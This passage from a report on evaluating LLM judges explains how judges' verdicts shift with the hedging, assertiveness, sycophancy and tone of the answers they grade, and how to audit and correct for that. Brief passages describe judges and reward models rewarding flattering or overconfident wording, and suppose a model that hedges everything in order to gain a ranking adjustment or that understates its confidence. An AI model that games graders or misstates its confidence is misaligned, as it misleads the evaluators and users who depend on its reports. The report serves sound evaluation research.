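| Plain: rejected | 8 | 20 | 28 |
| Total | 340 | 60 | 400 |

The judge accepts 93% of the plain answers and 85% of the hedged ones, so its bias against hedges is 8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 5 to 11. Its verdict switch rate, which counts switches in both directions, is (40 + 8) / 400 = 12%.

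McNemar's test shows whether chance could explain the bias. It ignores the 352 answers whose verdict stayed the same and asks how surprising a 40–8 split would be if switches in each direction were equally likely:

(40 − 8)² / (40 + 8) = 21.3

By chance alone, the statistic would exceed 3.84 about 5% of the time and reach 21.3 less than once in 100,000 audits. Zhou and colleagues use a slightly more cautious version that subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it, which gives 20.0 here and the same conclusion. The test assumes that the pairs are independent, so one answer to each of 400 questions is much better than ten answers to each of 40.

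An 8-point bias can seriously distort comparisons between models. Suppose models A and B answer every question correctly, but A hedges 10% of its answers and B hedges 60%. This judge would score A at about 92% and B at about 88%, a gap due entirely to wording.

JudgeBiasBench reports a different figure, the share of originally right verdicts that become wrong. In the invented audit it would be 40 / 372 = 10.8%. This figure excludes verdicts that were wrong from the start, so it doesn't attribute those errors to tone, but it also omits switches from wrong to right. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the reward models in the study, reversed 11.4% of its right verdicts when the researchers added biasing features. That was 288 verdicts, but another 243 went from wrong to right, and the difference was not quite significant by McNemar's test (p = .056). The 11.4% alone would make the judge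 look more biased than it is.

Some verdicts would change even without a rewrite, so the evaluator should also send the plain answers to the judge twice, as Lukassen and colleagues did. If 5% of the verdicts change on repetition, hedging accounts for only about 7 of the 12 percentage points in the switch rate. The audit should also include wrong answers, to check whether hedging makes the judge stricter with all answers.

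### Hiding tone from the judge

If the audit finds a bias, deleting hedges and pleasantries before grading can work well for a correctness score, but it removes the evidence needed for an honesty score. "Some customers are possibly counted twice" and "Some customers are very likely counted twice" both become "Some customers are counted twice", so a reply that understates the model's confidence gets the same mark as one that reports it well.

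Extracting claims keeps that evidence. One model reads the user's message and the reply, lists each claim in neutral words, and puts the exact words that weaken or strengthen it in a separate column. For the business plan, the entry would be "The revenue table counts some customers twice" and "possibly". A correctness grader then receives only the neutral claim and the spreadsheet. To score honesty, a second step compares the strength of the wording with the evaluated model's confidence. MASK's pipeline works similarly.

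The main argument for extraction is that tone can't affect a grader that never receives it. But the extractor does receive it, and may drop a claim because it sounds tentative, as van Nuenen and Sachdeva's classifier seems to have done. An evaluator can check for this by running the matched rewrites through the extractor, which should return the same claim each time and change only the wording column. Extraction also tends to lose implied claims, omissions, and the reply's layout.

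Some evaluators prefer to keep the whole reply and ask the judge separate questions about its content and its register. This is simpler, and a report can then show that one model is accurate but cold while another is warm but vague. Separate calls are safer, because a judge that answers both questions at once may let the reply's tone affect its verdict on the content. Hedges are a problem for this method too, because if the evaluator counts them as register, the content score measures only correctness. The judge should therefore get a third question, about commitment.

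### Pointwise grading and ties

Datta and Baitalik's judge penalised hedges only when it compared two answers, which appears to favour pointwise grading, where the judge scores each answer on its own. Pointwise grading also removes the effect of answer order. In JudgeBiasBench, moving the worse answer to first place reversed 9.6% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts and 52.8% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's.

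But grading answers separately doesn't guarantee neutrality. Reward models score each answer by itself, yet in JudgeBiasBench, confident wording still reversed between 6% and 28% of the seven reward models' correct preferences. EMBER's judges also penalised hedges when grading single answers. Grading answers separately also loses fine distinctions, because two answers that both pass may differ in ways that a direct comparison would reveal.

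Datta and Baitalik's judge was allowed to call a tie, which should help when two answers state the same fact, but it rarely did so for correct answers. A prompt should probably define a tie ("the same claims, whatever the tone") instead of just allowing one. That definition would be wrong for an honesty grader, because two answers can make the same claim without being equally honest.

### Adjusting rankings for style

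An evaluator who already has thousands of verdicts can correct the ranking statistically without changing the judge. The best-known example is Chatbot Arena (now Arena), where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. LMSYS (2024), which then ran the site, introduced a method called style control that August.

The ordinary ranking uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a strength β and predicts the winner of a comparison from the difference in strength. As Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang explain in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, style control adds terms for differences in style:

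P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + ...)

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. Each z is a difference in style between the two answers, and each γ is how strongly that difference affects votes. The regression estimates all the strengths and style effects together. For length, the difference is

z = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

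so answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by only .02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by .33. The other features count headers, bold text and lists.

In an invented example, models A and B are equally strong, but A's answers always have one more unit of a style that voters like, and the style coefficient γ is 0.4. A therefore wins σ(0.4), or about 60%, of their comparisons. The ordinary ranking would put A ahead, while the adjusted ranking would rank them equal. The regression can separate strength from style only if each model's style varies across comparisons. If A never hedged and B always did, their comparisons alone could not show whether voters preferred A or disliked hedges.

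Style control changed the 2024 rankings noticeably. GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Length had the largest effect. Li and colleagues warn that the analysis is observational. A worked explanation, for example, can make an answer both longer and better, in which case the adjustment takes away credit for quality.

LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, from April 2025, extended the method to emoji and emotional tone. Friendly answers beat neutral ones in 59% of comparisons. Tone mattered much less once the regression controlled for length and formatting, with a coefficient of .029 for a very positive tone and .238 for length. The adjustment lowered the rankings of Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick and raised that of Claude 3.7.

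One example from the post shows how this adjustment could go wrong. A user asks when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time. The model replies that this never happened, that moving a country is impossible, and that the question is nonsense. The post uses this reply as an example of very negative sentiment, but the reply is also right to reject the false premise. In the data, very negative answers beat negative ones 65% of the time and neutral ones 54% of the time. If many of the very negative answers were firm corrections like this one, adjusting for negative tone would partly adjust for honesty.

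Adding hedging to the formula would raise the same difficulty. The adjustment would compensate a model that loses votes because it hedges honestly, but it would compensate a model that hedges everything just as much, because γ reflects the number of hedges and not whether the model was unsure. The blogger ascl1u included a hedging score among 11 style features in a regression on Arena votes. Together the features predicted the winner with an AUC of .656, where .5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but that figure doesn't show how much hedging contributed.

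Arena still uses style control, and its *FAQ* gives it as a reason for choosing the Bradley–Terry model. LMArena has released the code as a package, Arena-Rank. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site returned its search leaderboard to the ordinary formula in August 2025 because style affected votes differently there. In May 2026 it added corrections for two other biases in some of its votes, towards the answer on the left and towards models from the same organisation as the earlier turns of the conversation. The changelog, which runs from July 2025 to late October 2026, mentions no control for sentiment or hedging. Scale AI runs a similar leaderboard, and its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes adjustments for length, formatting and loading time.

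### Training the judge against named biases

JudgeBiasBench shows how much judges differ before any retraining. The figures are the shares of right verdicts that became wrong.

| Judge | Assertiveness | Sycophancy | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.9% | 8.1% | 5.5% |
| o4-mini | 10.3% | 14.8% | 8.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35.3% | 39.7% | 22.3% |
| Prometheus 7B, trained for grading | 68.4% | 45.4% | 51.4% |

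A grader's accuracy on ordinary pairs is a poor guide to how well it resists bias. Two reward models with almost identical accuracy, 83.1% and 83.0%, had 23.3% and 11.4% of their correct verdicts reversed across all the biases tested. An evaluator choosing a judge should therefore audit the candidates for bias as well as compare their accuracy.

To reduce the biases, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o write additional wrong answers that emphasised one biasing feature at a time. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, by rewarding it for choosing the better answer.

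| Training | Accuracy, original pairs | Accuracy, biased pairs | Right verdicts reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.8% | 61.4% | 26.9% |
| Ordinary pairs only | 73.1% | 64.9% | 20.7% |
| Ordinary and biased pairs | 72.1% | 77.4% | 10.8% |

Training the judge with the biased pairs roughly halved its rate of reversals compared with training on ordinary pairs, but lowered its scores on four general benchmarks by 0.7 to 3.7 points. Adding more biased pairs didn't reduce the reversals further, and it lowered the score on one of those benchmarks, RMB, from 60.7% to 53.2%.

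The middle columns also suggest that the judge may have overcorrected. A judge that ignored tone should do about equally well on both sets, but this one was five points better on the biased pairs. In those pairs the confident or flattering answer is always the worse one, in both training and testing, so the judge may have learned to penalize confidence and flattery. If so, it would mark down a model that was rightly confident. Testing it on pairs where the confident answer is the better one would show whether it does this.

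This kind of retraining suits a correctness judge better than an honesty judge. JudgeBiasBench lists assertiveness under "superficial quality", along with formatting and length, so it trains judges to ignore the difference between "undoubtedly" and "possibly". An honesty judge would need training examples that include the model's confidence and reward wording that matches it.

### The tone of the judge's own prompt

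The evaluator's tone can matter as well as the model's. In *Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?* (September 2026), Zhang and Li asked eight LLM judges to score how relevant passages were to search queries, from 0 to 3. They kept the scoring rules fixed but varied the surrounding sentences across five levels of politeness, from "Don't waste my time with explanations" to elaborate gratitude, with three paraphrases of each level.

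Only one judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, responded strongly and consistently. With the neutral prompt its scores averaged .54 above those of human assessors. Both rudeness and deference made it stricter, and its agreement with the assessors (kappa) rose from .43 to about .48. That looks like better judgment, but Zhang and Li explain it as a change in strictness. If Δ is the judge's leniency with the neutral prompt and D is the change in its average score, they calculate

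A = |Δ + D| − |Δ|

When A is negative, the tone has moved the judge's average closer to the human average, and agreement should rise. For example, if a tone lowered DeepSeek's scores by .20, A would be |.54 − .20| − .54 = −.20. With stricter prompts and more lenient assessors, the same shift would reduce agreement. Across seven of the judges, A and the change in agreement had a rank correlation of −.68 when the researchers measured them on separate halves of the queries.

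The judges' rankings of passages changed much less. On a standard measure of ranking quality that runs from 0 to 1, the largest change was .011. The order of passages still changed sometimes, and the rank correlation between the rankings under a polite or rude prompt and those under the neutral prompt was as low as .74.

Searching for relevant passages is very different from judging honesty, and the rude prompts differed in more than tone because they also discouraged explanation. Still, the result gives an evaluator reason to distrust comparisons between pass rates from different prompts, even if the scoring rules are identical. Comparing models under one prompt is safer. Trying several paraphrases is also worthwhile, because one deferential paraphrase cut Gemini 3.5 Flash's agreement from .45 to .27, while two equally polite ones did not.

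### Auditing in other languages

A grader that passes an audit in English may fail one in Japanese, because the languages have different norms for hedging. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, had three models answer 7,494 exam questions in each of five languages and include an epistemic marker in each answer. In Japanese, 59% of GPT-4o's markers were weakeners, which express uncertainty. Strengtheners, which express certainty, made up 42% of its markers in English, 53% in German and 80% in Mandarin. These differences broadly match linguists' findings about human speakers.

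The researchers then recruited 45 bilingual speakers each of French, German and Japanese. Participants saw the start of a model's answer to a hard geography question, in English or their other language, and chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer.

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People relied on answers with strengtheners | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| GPT-4o's answers with strengtheners were wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
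| Estimated risk of relying on a wrong answer | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |

The last row is the product of the other two. It is a rough estimate, because it combines reliance measured on geography questions with error rates measured on exam questions, and assumes that people trust right and wrong answers equally. The models date from 2024, so their error rates are out of date.

Rathi and colleagues' finding about readers is more useful for an audit. People relied more on answers with any kind of marker, including weakeners, in Japanese than in English. A hedge that makes an English reader cautious may do less to warn a Japanese one. A grader that applies English values to Japanese hedges may therefore accept a reply as suitably cautious when Japanese readers would trust it too much. The Japanese speakers in Terranova and colleagues' study read less confidence into the strongest expressions.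 But Terranova and colleagues asked how confident an answer sounded, whereas Rathi and colleagues asked whether people would rely on it, and the two can differ.

The evaluator should audit each language separately and have native speakers do the rewriting. Unnatural sentences can distort the result, as Datta and Baitalik found with the Hindi in their pilot. The human check will also be less certain in some languages. When three annotators rated the strength of GPT-4o's markers, their kappa was .45 in English, .37 in Japanese and .26 in Mandarin. With agreement that low, an evaluator needs more readers per rewrite and should be slower to conclude that the grader is wrong when it disagrees with them.

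### What an evaluation report should disclose

Readers of an honesty evaluation need to be able to work out how much of a score could come from tone. A report should therefore include:

- whether the score measures correctness or honesty, and how it treats hedged and evasive replies
- the judge's exact version and full prompt, including the sentences around the scoring rules, and whether it had a reference answer
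- whether it graded answers singly or in pairs, and, for pairs, whether it saw both orders and could declare ties
- how the evaluator measured the model's confidence, and from how many samples
- the matched rewrites, the results of the human check, and the number of verdicts that switched in each direction, separately for warmth and commitment and for each language
- how many verdicts changed when the judge saw the same answer twice
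- all scores before and after any correction, with the formula

Publishing the replies and verdicts as well would let others repeat the analysis, but real users' conversations are often private. Arena compromises by publishing its ranking code and part of its data, as its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* explains. It has also logged every change of method since July 2025. Such a log is useful because a score can change when the model hasn't. In October 2026, for example, many models' scores shifted after Arena revised how it measures agents' reliability on the command line.
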